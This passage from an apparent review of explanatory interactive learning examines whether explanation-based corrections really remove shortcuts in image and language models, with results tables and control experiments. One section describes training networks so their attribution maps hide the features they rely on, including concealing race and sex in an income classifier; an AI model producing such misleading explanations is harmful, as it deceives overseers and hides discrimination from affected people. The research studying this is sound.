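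Explanatory interactive learning is supposed to make discoveries like this possible, since correcting one known fault exposed another that nobody had marked. But researchers, not ordinary users, found it while examining hundreds of maps for signs of shortcuts. They described the corners as another possible shortcut and left the skin photographs out of their remaining tests, so their experiments do not show how much the corners affected the predictions.

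## Do corrections remove the shortcut?

Corrections usually work on small images with planted patches, where the corrected network classifies well even when the patches are misleading. But an explanation method other than the one used in training may still highlight the patches in the same network. Researchers seldom have a clean test set for real photographs, and the evidence that a shortcut has gone is weaker there.

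### Six methods on the same images

Friedrich and colleagues compared six correction methods on digits and clothing with patches in the corners, and on skin-lesion photographs. The main test set for the skin lesions leaves out every photograph with a coloured patch, the known shortcut there. The masks were correct and covered the whole training set. These are the average test accuracies over five runs:

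| Correction | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, trained without patches | 98.8% | 89.1% | not available |
| None | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
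| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

On the digits, every method comes within about two points of the network trained without patches. The methods differ more on the clothing, where the patches lower the uncorrected network's score by 31 points. The input-gradient penalty recovers all of that loss, the Grad-CAM and contextual decomposition penalties recover about two-thirds, and HINT recovers none. Success on the digits is therefore a poor guide to how a method will do on other data. The results for the penalties and HINT are also somewhat inflated, because Friedrich and colleagues tuned these methods on images with random patches.

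The input-gradient penalty overcame the patches with masks for only a few dozen randomly chosen images out of 60,000. Counterexamples needed considerably more images, probably because adding fifty to 60,000 hardly changes how often the patch matches the label.

In practice, users discover a shortcut only after a model has learned it. Friedrich and colleagues simulated this by training a network for 50 passes through the data before switching the correction on. Four of the methods still restored the test accuracy, but the influence-function and contextual decomposition penalties did not. With the input-gradient penalty, accuracy fell sharply before recovering. This penalty is very large at first because the network already relies heavily on the patches. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that more careful tuning would avoid the fall.

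### Overfitting to the explanation method

Accuracy can reveal a shortcut only if the test images break the pattern. Friedrich and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the shortcut an attribution map highlights. Their wrong-reason score is

WR = Σ (B · M) / Σ M

where the sums run over the pixels, M is 1 on the shortcut and 0 elsewhere, and B is 1 for each pixel whose attribution exceeds a threshold, such as the average over all the test maps. If a map highlights 4 of the 16 pixels in a patch, the score is 25%.

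A penalty lowers this score most when the same explanation method produces the maps for training and for testing. Friedrich and colleagues call this overfitting to the explainer. An obvious reply is to penalise several explanations at once, which Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) tried in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (XIL is short for explanatory interactive learning). Their loss adds up the separate penalties, each with its own weight. The table gives wrong-reason scores on the digits:

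| Correction | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| Influence-function penalty | 2.0% | 15.2% | 37.7% |
| Counterexamples | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% |
| All three penalties | 0.0% | 3.5% | 27.9% |

The network in the second row appears to ignore the patches completely when checked with input gradients, but LIME highlights nearly a third of the patch.

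It is unclear which of these maps is right. This network classifies 98.8% of the test images correctly even though their patches are random, so it can't be relying on the patches much. The other corrected networks in the table have similar accuracy and LIME scores, which suggests that LIME highlights some patch pixels whether or not the network uses them. The LIME score of a network trained without patches would help settle this, but neither comparison includes one.

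The combined penalty gives low scores for the explanations it includes and a slightly lower one for LIME. Accuracy stays about the same, at 98.3%. Combining penalties requires more computation and another set of weights to tune, and the Grad-CAM score is higher with all three penalties (3.5%) than with the Grad-CAM penalty alone (1.5%). However, HINT's accuracy on the clothing data rose from 58.2% to 89.4% when the input-gradient penalty was added.

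Corrections can improve a network's explanations without improving its predictions. In *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022) used Grad-CAM explanations to train networks on images of clothing with added patches. The overlap between the explanation map and the garment, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.27 to 0.65 when the masks marked the patches as irrelevant, and to 0.44 when they marked the garment as relevant. Accuracy fell slightly in both cases, from 87.7% to 85.5% and 85.2% respectively. But the corrections apparently had little accuracy to recover, because 87.7% is already close to what Friedrich and colleagues' network achieved without any patches.

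### Changing the map but not the model

A network can also learn to produce a misleading map. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) further trained ImageNet networks with an extra term in the loss. One version shrank the scores of the pixels that the original map had highlighted most. Another penalized the squared difference between the map and a chosen pattern, such as a frame around the edge of the picture. With the frame as the target, one network's Grad-CAM maps met the criterion for a successful deception on 97% of 10,000 test images, while its accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 74.2%.

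Heo and colleagues then checked whether manipulating a network's map had also changed which pixels the network relied on. They altered the pixels of each image step by step, starting with those that the original map ranked highest. The manipulated network's predictions deteriorated almost exactly as fast as the original network's. Altering pixels in the order ranked by the new map did less damage than altering them at random. The manipulated network was still using the old pixels, and the new map highlighted parts of the image that mattered less than average.

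They warn that a developer could hide discrimination in this way. Their example is an income classifier whose explanation gave a lot of weight to race and sex. After the manipulation, the classifier was about as accurate as before, but its explanation no longer showed either feature.

The extra loss terms in these experiments have the same form as the penalties and rewards meant to correct a model. An explanation penalty falls whether the network stops using the patch or the patch merely stops appearing in the explanation, so a low penalty alone doesn't prove that the model was corrected. On the digits, test accuracy shows that the network did stop using the patches. It could use the pen strokes instead, whereas the ImageNet networks probably had no equally good substitute for the pixels they were trained to keep out of their explanations.

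A model can still rely on a shortcut that adds nothing to the input-gradient penalty. Suppose the shortcut is a patch that is either black (x = 0) or white (x = 1) in the training images, and that it contributes 3x² − 2x³ to the score for a class. The derivative, 6x(1 − x), is zero at both shades, so the patch adds nothing to the penalty on any training image. Yet changing it from black to white raises the score by 1. The penalty doesn't capture this change because a gradient measures only the effect of very small changes to an image, and the score rises at the shades between black and white.

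Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) prove a related result in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* for a regression function whose gradient for the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point. The function's output can still change with that feature, and the change is small only if the whole function is very smooth. In practice, a developer can impose smoothness only on the model as a whole, which may also weaken its response to the features it should use. The researchers show the same effect in a small neural network with two input features. Its class boundary ignored the irrelevant feature near each training point but curved elsewhere, until they added a strong penalty on large weights.

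They propose changing the marked pixels during training, so that the loss for an image becomes

ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + ε · m), y)

Here ℓ is the usual loss, m is the mask, α is a weight, and the maximum is over all changes ε up to a fixed size. This is similar to using counterexamples, but the procedure searches for the most damaging change to the marked pixels instead of using a random one. The search becomes difficult when a mask covers many pixels. Combining this method with the input-gradient penalty gave the best results, cutting the error rate by 20% to 90% compared with the best earlier method.

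### Skin lesions

On the skin photographs, the Grad-CAM penalty reduced the wrong-reason score from 35.2% to 0.9% when measured with Grad-CAM, from 33.2% to 11.9% with input gradients, and from 63.6% to 34.7% with LIME. Test accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Counterexamples barely changed the wrong-reason scores.

One possible explanation is that the patches did little harm on these test images. About half of the benign lesions have no patch, so the uncorrected network had to learn another way to recognise them, and the test set contains only lesions without patches.

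In a supplement, Friedrich and colleagues report a second test, in which the benign photographs contain patches and the malignant ones are unchanged. A network that uses the patches as a sign of a benign lesion should do better on this test than on the first.

| Correction | Benign lesions with patches | Benign lesions without patches | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 88.4% | 4.6 |
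| Grad-CAM penalty | 92.3% | 88.4% | 3.9 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 |
| HINT | 92.8% | 87.7% | 5.1 |
| Counterexamples | 92.6% | 87.5% | 5.1 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 94.2% | 88.1% | 6.1 |
| Influence-function penalty | 94.5% | 80.3% | 14.2 |

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the corrected networks still use the patches to some extent. The Grad-CAM penalty almost cleared the patches from the Grad-CAM maps, but the difference in performance between photographs with and without patches shrank by less than a point, and with several other methods it grew. Some of this difference may have another cause, because the photographs with patches show different lesions, which may be easier to classify. Painting over the patches and testing the same photographs again would show how much of the difference comes from the patches themselves.

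### Diseased leaves on agar

Schramowski and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a shortcut in their own plant research. They wanted a network to distinguish healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with the fungus *Cercospora beticola*. They cut discs from the leaves, laid them on agar (a nutrient jelly) and photographed them with an ordinary colour camera and a hyperspectral one, which records many wavelengths of light for each pixel. Only about half of the infected discs had visible spots.

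The network's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) was 89% on the colour images and 99% on the hyperspectral ones. Because the task is hard, 99% looked suspicious. The researchers grouped the Grad-CAM maps by similarity and found that the hyperspectral network recognised infected samples by the agar, even where the leaf had obvious spots. The agar around infected leaves did reflect light differently.

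A plant physiologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, so the masks marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant. With a Grad-CAM penalty, the hyperspectral network's maps moved onto the leaf and often highlighted the spots. The colour network scored 87%, but no setting of the penalty fully stopped it from using the background. Schramowski and colleagues explain that the signs of disease in the leaf lie mainly outside the visible spectrum, so the colour network had less evidence in the leaf to use instead.

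They had no photographs of leaves on a neutral background. Instead, they replaced the agar in the test images with a uniform filling, which was the average of either the area outside the leaves or the whole image:

| Background in the hyperspectral test images | No correction | Grad-CAM penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original agar | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the area outside the leaves | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

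Without the correction, accuracy could fall to 50%, no better than guessing. The correction prevented most of this loss but lowered accuracy on the original images by four points. It did not remove the shortcut completely. If the corrected network had not used the background, its accuracy would have stayed at 95% whatever replaced the agar. Instead, it fell by 8 to 13 points, although the network's Grad-CAM maps lay on the leaf. Artificial edges around the leaf may account for some of the fall.

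Another of their experiments used everyday photographs of five kinds of object. Many of the horse pictures had the same source tag in the lower left corner, and the uncorrected network relied on it. After the correction, the maps no longer highlighted the tag, and accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Accuracy should fall when a model stops using a clue that still works on the test images, so a drop can be a sign of success. But a correction that merely damaged the model would also lower accuracy.

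### Gender classification

Some shortcuts lead to unfair treatment, so correcting them might make a model fairer as well as more accurate. Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*. They collected 1,830 photographs of single people, half labelled male and half female, and trained a network to predict the label. Such networks often rely on the surroundings, such as objects associated with men or women. To simulate feedback, the researchers used existing outlines of the people and marked everything outside them as irrelevant.

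They tried counterexamples with altered backgrounds, an explanation penalty, and both together, in 22 variants. The variants differed in the number of counterexamples per image, in the explanation method, and in whether the program selected images on which the network was uncertain or ones it had classified correctly with high confidence. These are some of the results, with the background's share of the explanation measured by Grad-CAM:

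| Correction | Accuracy | Share of explanation on background | Share of errors on men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 74% | 46.2% / 53.8% |
| 1 counterexample, uncertain images | 75.4% | 70% | 47.2% / 52.8% |
| 5 counterexamples, uncertain images | 71.2% | 82% | 51.3% / 48.7% |
| 5 counterexamples, confident images | 66.1% | 58% | 48.0% / 52.0% |
| Penalty, confident images | 71.1% | 67% | 47.4% / 52.6% |
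| Penalty and 1 counterexample, confident images | 73.3% | 51% | 47.1% / 52.9% |

Most of the 22 variants shifted attention from the background to the person, and the confident images worked better for this than the uncertain ones. Only two variants were more accurate than the uncorrected network, both by less than a point.

Satriani and colleagues see potential for fairer classifiers in the more even split of errors between men and women, but their results support this only weakly. Out of every 100 test photographs, the uncorrected network misclassified about 12 men and 14 women. The network corrected with five counterexamples and confident images misclassified about 16 men and 18 women. The split became more even, but the network made more errors on both groups, and the gap between them shrank by the equivalent of one or two of the 257 test photographs.

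The split also does not seem to depend on the shortcut. The most even split came from five counterexamples with uncertain images, and that network's explanations focused more on the background than they had before any correction. The masks also treated clothing as part of the person, so the feedback could not discourage the network from judging by clothes.

### Castings and welds

Corrections might also help when nobody has identified a shortcut. Gramelt, Höfer and Schmid (2024), in *Interactive Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial Settings*, trained networks to spot defects in photographs of metal castings and welding seams. A simulated user marked the defect, and the program added copies of the photograph zoomed in or out on it. After ten rounds on the castings, accuracy was 92% with these copies and 89% with ordinary active learning. But active learning also reached 92%, without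 corrected explanations, when it added images similar to those the network had misclassified. Combining the two additions gave 93%. On the welding seams, the combination reached 88%, against 83% for either addition alone, but accuracy there varied by several points between rounds.

### When another shortcut takes over

After a correction removes one shortcut, the network still has to fit the same labels. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) links shortcuts to a "Principle of Least Effort", under which networks learn whatever is easiest to learn. The easiest remaining feature may be another shortcut, such as the dark corners in the skin photographs.

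Some predictions can get worse even if the network relies on the second shortcut no more than before. Alavi (2026) explains how in *Peel, Don't Whack*, using a simplified linear model in which each feature casts a vote for a class. If a feature points to the right class in a share ρ of the training examples, and the features are otherwise independent, the weight of its vote is

log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

Suppose that the appearance of a lesion is right 90% of the time, which gives it a weight of 2.2, and that a coloured patch and dark corners are each right 95% of the time, which gives each a weight of 2.9. The model is correct when the votes for the right class outweigh the others. For lesions whose own appearance points the right way, the totals are:

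| Patch | Dark corners | Total before correction | Total after removing the patch's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Misleads | Agrees | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Agrees | Misleads | 2.2 | −0.7 |
| Misleads | Misleads | −3.7 | −0.7 |

The correction changes the prediction for the third row from right to wrong. The corners have the same weight as before, but the patch no longer outweighs them. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

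Alavi proves that in this model, extending a correction to another shortcut never lowers the accuracy of the worst-off group, though it may lower that of other groups. Corrections don't have to remove every shortcut, because the model classifies all four groups correctly once the valid feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined. If the dark corners predicted the correct label only 80% of the time, their weight would be 1.4, and removing the patch would be enough. Deep networks showed the same pattern in tests on cat and dog photographs with four planted shortcuts.

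The theory assumes that every training image is an edited copy with the shortcut randomised. When Alavi edited only half of the images in a simulation, the corrected shortcuts kept some of their weight. Training with counterexamples also mixes edited and unedited images, because the originals stay in the training set.

A single accuracy figure can hide these changes, because gains in one group cancel losses in another. To find them, a tester can change each suspected shortcut in otherwise identical images and record the accuracy for every combination (16 groups for four shortcuts). Testing one shortcut at a time is not enough, because in the first row of the table the uncorrected model still answers correctly when only the patch or only the corners are misleading, and goes wrong only when both are. It also helps to record the model's score, which drops from 8.1 to 2.2 before any answer changes.

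Any edit can disturb a network, so Alavi compares each edit's effect with that of a harmless edit of the same kind, such as swapping one background for another of the same type. For the skin lesions, a tester would take the same photographs and paint over the patches alone, the corners alone, and both together, with an equal area of plain skin painted over as a control. This test would still cover only the shortcuts on the tester's list.

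## Do the gains come from what the user said?

Accuracy can rise after a correction for reasons unrelated to what the user marked. An extra term in the training loss makes it harder for a network to fit its training data closely, and that alone sometimes improves predictions on new data. Researchers call this effect regularisation. To test for it, an experimenter can replace the user's masks with meaningless ones and leave everything else unchanged. If the meaningless masks help as much as the correct ones, the gain comes from regularisation rather than the user's knowledge.

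### Masks in the wrong place

Friedrich and colleagues ran this test on their digits and clothing images. An arbitrary mask marked a rectangle of 15 pixels in the middle of the top or bottom edge, away from both the patch and the digit. An incomplete mask covered half of the correct region, and an empty mask marked nothing. For HINT, which rewards a network for using relevant pixels, the correct region is the digit, and for the other methods it is the patch. The table shows the average change in test accuracy on the digits, in percentage points, compared with the uncorrected network's 78.9%:

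| Correction | Empty mask | Arbitrary mask | Half the region | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | +1.0 | +3.3 | +19.6 | +19.9 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | +1.8 | −4.2 | +9.5 | +18.5 |
| Influence-function penalty | +1.5 | −22.1 | +17.2 | +20.2 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | +3.5 | +17.8 | +17.9 | +18.2 |
| HINT | −0.4 | +4.1 | +17.7 | +17.7 |
| Counterexamples | +0.2 | +0.3 | +6.7 | +20.0 |

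For the input-gradient penalty and the counterexamples, the content of the mask clearly matters. On the digits, the contextual decomposition penalty gained nearly as much from arbitrary masks as from correct ones, so its success there is not evidence that the network learned from the user's marks. On the clothing images, it gained 12.2 points from arbitrary masks and 18.4 from correct ones, so at most about a third of the gain came from what the user marked. Friedrich and colleagues also report that even empty masks helped this method, but the 3.5-point gain is smaller than the variation between runs.

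The influence-function penalty also depends on the mask, but in a less desirable way. Its average loss was 22.1 points, with a standard deviation of 39.6. We would see roughly these figures if the network ended up guessing in two of five runs and improved slightly in the other three. Friedrich and colleagues also suspect that training collapsed. On the clothing images, the average loss was 37.3 points.

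On the digits, most methods gained nearly as much from half masks as from whole ones. Counterexamples were an exception, because a copy with half the patch scrambled still contains the other half, whose shade reveals the label. The Grad-CAM penalty also lost about half its gain. On the clothing images, the input-gradient penalty gained 24.2 points from half masks and 31.1 from whole ones. HINT gained 21 points there from masks of half the garment and nothing from masks of the whole garment, which is hard to explain by what the masks showed.

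The arbitrary masks were a weak test. They covered pixels near the edge that are nearly always black, so a network lost little information by ignoring them.

### Human attention and random numbers

An earlier, harsher test produced the best-known negative result in this field. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) examined HINT on its original task, visual question answering (VQA), along with a similar method called self-critical reasoning (SCR). SCR penalises a model when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does, or when the most important region favours a wrong answer.

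They trained the same network with four kinds of guidance. The first was the human attention maps. The second reversed the maps, giving each region one minus its human score, so that the model learned to look where people had not. The third assigned each region a random score, and the fourth drew new random scores on every pass through the data. These are the results for HINT, on the dataset whose common answers differ between training and testing and on an ordinary dataset where they stay the same:

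| Guidance | Training accuracy, answers differ | Test accuracy, answers differ | Test accuracy, answers stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Human attention maps | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| Reversed maps | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| Random scores | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| New random scores on every pass | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |

The gain of eight points was the same whatever the maps contained. SCR reached 49.1% or 49.2% with each of the four kinds of guidance. Statistical tests found no significant difference among the versions of either method.

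Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to forgetting. Any disturbance that weakens a model's tendency to answer "tennis" to every question about sport will raise its score on a test set where the usual answer is different. The disturbance should also lower its accuracy on the training data and on an ordinary test set, where the tendency is useful, and the table shows both losses.

To check this account, they wrote a loss that uses no maps at all:

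L = BCE(P, A) + BCE(P, 0)

BCE is cross-entropy with each possible answer treated as a separate yes-or-no question. P holds the model's scores, A holds the correct answers, and 0 is a target that marks every answer wrong. For a correct answer with score p, the two terms add up to −log p − log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5, so the loss discourages confidence in any answer. With this loss on a fixed 1% of the training data, test accuracy was 48.9% when the answers differed and 62.6% when they stayed the same. Both are higher than HINT's accuracies with human maps.

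The human maps did have some effect, although the accuracy gain came from something else. On the ordinary dataset, HINT lost 3 points with human maps and about 5 with random scores. The models also relied on relevant regions more often with human maps than with the other kinds of guidance. Shrestha and colleagues counted an answer as properly grounded if the region that influenced it most was among the three most relevant ones. With human maps, 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's met this standard.

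### The defenders' reply

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, object to the conditions of such tests. These models often work from features that another program extracts from the photograph, and the features frequently misrepresent what is in it. If the features for a bunch of green bananas don't record that they are green, teaching the model to use those features cannot help it answer a question about the bananas' color. Reich and Schultz found that the methods could be much more effective when the relevant information was present in training and testing. This is a good reason not to abandon the methods, but it doesn't show that the original gains came from what the user said, because random scores matched those gains under the same poor conditions.

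*VisFIS* (2022) offers a better reply, because its method, which adds four terms to the training loss, brought no improvement when the guidance was random. The researchers then randomised the guidance for one term at a time on questions about computer-generated scenes. Randomising the term that trains the model to answer from the important regions alone did the most damage, since randomly chosen regions often leave out what the question is about. Randomising the term that trains the model to keep its output the same when unimportant regions change did no harm. That term may be working as ordinary regularisation, even though the method as a whole depends on the human input.

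### Better predictions without better maps

A mask is supposed to help by moving the model's attention to the right place. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), who initially believed this, tested it on chest X-rays in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*.

The first task was to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two sources. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one source, and in testing 90% came from the other, so a network that relied on the source would often be wrong in testing. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the sources differed visibly. The second task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The masks were boxes around the signs of disease.

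Besides the input-gradient penalty, they tried GradMask, which penalises gradients of the difference between the two classes' scores outside the mask. Their own method, ActDiff, makes a copy of each image with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, and adds to the loss

λ ‖h(copy) − h(image)‖

where h is the network's internal representation. The network sees the whole image but has to represent it as if the surroundings were noise. As a control, they also trained a network on the shuffled copies alone.

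The table gives two measures for each task. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Overlap compares the input-gradient map with the mask on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
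| Input-gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff improved the predictions most, though its maps moved slightly further from the disease. GradMask had the best maps, but its predictions were still no better than chance. On the heart task, the maps of the network with the highest AUC highlighted the patients' shoulders more than the uncorrected network's did. Across all their X-ray runs, Viviano and colleagues found no relationship between prediction quality and map quality. The two did rise together on artificial images of crosses with a misleading box in the corner, so tests on planted shortcuts may mislead about how corrections work on real images.

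These results don't show whether the masks' content mattered, because the comparison is with networks trained without masks, not with networks trained with random masks. The circle, at least, contained no knowledge about any individual patient. When the training data did not contain the shortcut, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 on hearts and from 0.76 to 0.60 on pneumonia.

Viviano and colleagues point out that they used small samples and extreme differences between training and testing. They also suggest that the maps might mislead because a network can learn a visual pattern from inside the mask and then respond to the same pattern outside it. A highlighted shoulder therefore need not mean that the network is using the shoulder to identify the hospital.

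### Altering the marked pixels

The input-gradient penalty also has a side effect that does not depend on what the user said. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo and colleagues observe that the penalty needs a smooth model and can also make a model smoother, because a network can reduce its gradients on the marked pixels by reducing them everywhere. The model then becomes less responsive to every feature.

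Researchers measured the penalty's effect on a difficult set of digit images, in which half of each image is a decoy and every pixel of that half reveals the label. After training with the penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy half was only 0.0023, but this was still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit half, so the network had become insensitive to both. When they instead trained a network to withstand changes to the decoy half, the gradient there was 6.7, but this was only a twentieth of the gradient on the digit half. This second network still responded to the decoy but relied far more on the digit.

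Besides searching for the most damaging change, they tried two other ways to alter the marked pixels. One adds random noise. The other gives every marked pixel a range of values and carries the ranges through the network to find the lowest score the correct class could receive. The table shows each network's accuracy on the group where it did worst. For the digits and the plant leaves, each class is a group. For the skin lesions, the groups are benign with a patch, benign without a patch, and malignant.

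| Method | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Group labels, no masks | 28.1% | 58.0% | 58.5% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise on marked pixels | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Worst change, found by search | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Search and gradient penalty together | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

Searching for the worst change did better than the gradient penalty on all three datasets. Random noise did worse, and a simple calculation by Heo and colleagues shows why it fails when the marked region is large. Suppose that D irrelevant features each equal the answer exactly, and one relevant feature equals the answer plus noise with variance 1/K. A linear model trained with random changes to the irrelevant features gives the relevant one a weight of

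K / (K + D)

When K = 10, the weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature, 0.5 with ten, and 0.025 with 392, which is half the pixels in a 28-by-28 image. Independent noise on many pixels averages out, so the model can still predict the answer from their mean.

The method in the second row of the table needs no explanation feedback. It uses group labels to focus training on whichever group has the highest loss. Heo and colleagues consider the comparison unfair because masks contain more information, but it is useful for showing how much that information adds. On the skin lesions, the patch's location added less than two points over group labels when the network learned it through the gradient penalty, and nine points with the best method. On the digits, the average accuracy over all classes was 15.1% without correction, 64.1% with group labels and 72.5% with the gradient penalty. If training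 used the same groups as the evaluation, the group labels for this dataset were just the digits, so most of the improvement over no correction required no information about the decoy.

The skin-lesion figures also need care because the gradient penalty mostly made the network more likely to call a lesion benign. On photographs without patches, it raised accuracy on benign lesions from 55.9% to 67.1% but lowered it on malignant ones from 79.6% to 63.2%, and the average of the two fell from 67.8% to 65.2%. With the search and the gradient penalty together, the average rose from 67.8% to 70.0%, so about two points of the gain in the worst group reflect a better ability to tell the lesions apart.

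### Highlighted words and word lists

In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on sentences from film reviews in which annotators had highlighted the important words. A penalty pulled the model's importance scores towards the highlights. Accuracy on new sentences from the same source stayed at about 94%, while accuracy on a set of full-length film reviews rose from 89.8% to 95.5%. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, several versions of the penalty raised the F1 score from 0.46 to between 0.52 and 0.55 on a different dataset from the one used in training.

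They then replaced the highlights with ready-made lists of words that express feelings, and accuracy on the full-length reviews was 95.8%. The lists reflect human knowledge of which words matter, but nobody had to read the training sentences, so what the annotators said about each one added nothing to accuracy on these reviews. The highlights did better in tests of particular skills, such as handling typing errors, where only one of the models trained with lists beat the uncorrected model on average.

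Another of their experiments varied the amount of highlighting. It started from 1,000 labelled sentences and tested the model on film reviews and versions of them edited to change their meaning. Without highlights, the model classified every version correctly for 71.8% of reviews. The figure was 73.8% with ten minutes of highlighting (five sentences) and 73.4% with 24 hours (783 sentences). These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so there may have been no gain. If there was one, and it came from what the highlights contained, highlighting 150 times as many sentences should have increased it.

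On unfamiliar reviews, half an hour of highlighting improved the model about as much as a day of labelling, and Joshi and colleagues recommend highlighting when time is short. The half hour covered only 16 sentences, compared with 615 for the day of labelling, so it is plausible that much of the improvement came from the extra loss term rather than from the user's choice of words to highlight. Training on 16 sentences with randomly highlighted words would test this.

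*Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction* (2023) tested whether the content of full-sentence explanations matters for programs that identify how two people or things in a text are related, for example by marriage. Randomly corrupting the explanations did not significantly change how much they helped. The researchers attribute the benefit to the additional text, which gives the model more material to adjust during training. Automatically generated text that was not based on human explanations worked about as well.

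More recent work has looked at whether highlights make training more consistent. If highlights indicate which words a model should use, models trained from different random starts should agree more often. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) compares three such runs for each model. BERT's predictions agreed more across runs than those of Pythia, another language model, both with and without training on the highlights. The highlights also increased agreement in more cases for BERT, so the effect of the same human input varied with the model.

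### Telling the model something it does not know

*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) uses an artificial task to test when explanations can help a model. Each input is a list of 20 numbers, and the first two determine which others to count. If a list begins with 962 and 1, for example, its label depends on whether it contains more 80s than 40s. If it begins with 962 and 2, the comparison is between 17s and 27s. The explanation for both lists is "962, 80, 40, 17, 27". For each new list, a program retrieves explanations given for earlier lists and adds them to the model's input.

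With 500 such rules and 5,000 training examples, accuracy was below 65% without explanations and above 98% with them. Without explanations, ten times as many examples raised accuracy to only 87%. With only a few rules, the model learned them from the labels and did as well without explanations as with them, so explanations are valuable when they supply information that the examples leave uncertain.

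The model must also be able to connect an explanation with the right cases. Hase and Bansal tested this with lists of numbers, in which the first number links each list to its explanation. When they removed that number, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%. Retrieving human explanations brought no improvement on three real datasets, and they conclude that at least one of the conditions for success was missing.

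In a version of the experiment especially relevant to corrections, Hase and Bansal shortened the explanation to the two numbers that mattered, such as 80 and 40. A person would read this as an instruction to count those numbers and ignore the rest, but the network processed it as two more numbers at the end of a list. Accuracy was only about 75%, the score of a model that cannot tell the relevant pair from the irrelevant one. The two pairs point to the same label half the time, so such a model is right in all of those cases and in half of the others.

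A mask with a gradient penalty avoids this problem because the formula defines what the mark means. In the grey-patch images, the labels also fit the patch and the pen strokes equally well, and a user can resolve that ambiguity. A comment on a database query can likewise name the column the user wanted, and Elgohary and colleagues found that their correction program repaired far fewer queries when they shuffled the comments. In the visual question answering tests, by contrast, a model could gain eight points just by becoming less confident in its habitual answers, and any map could have that effect.

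## How accurate are users' corrections?

A wrong correction can harm a model that learns from the correction's content. Most experiments on training methods avoid this problem by taking corrections from known answers. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) instead measured the corrections people make. In two experiments, 713 people checked and corrected the explanations of what they believed was an image classifier.

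### Moving a box onto a face

The researchers placed boxes on heavily blurred photographs. About 60% of the boxes were exactly on the human face in the photograph, and the others either covered a quarter of it or missed it completely. There was no classifier, but the participants thought that one had looked for the face and produced the box as its explanation. They had six seconds per image to confirm the box with a click if it was in the right place, or move it to where they thought the face was. They could not change its size.

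Each response got a score between 0 and 1:

overlap = (area shared by the person's box and the true box) / (area of the true box)

In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 images each, and the average overlap was 0.76. The average was 0.88 on images that a pilot study had shown to be easy and 0.62 on difficult ones. In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 images, and the average in the second session was 0.78.

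Overlap was also higher when the model's box was right (0.80) than when it was wrong (0.69), but this does not show that people deferred to the model. Anyone who confirms a correct box automatically scores 1, while a wrong box has to be moved by hand. It is more useful to compare the boxes before and after people responded to them:

| Model's box | Overlap before | Overlap after |
|---|---|---|
| Right, first experiment | 1.00 | 0.80 |
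| Wrong, first experiment | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Right, second experiment | 1.00 | 0.84 |
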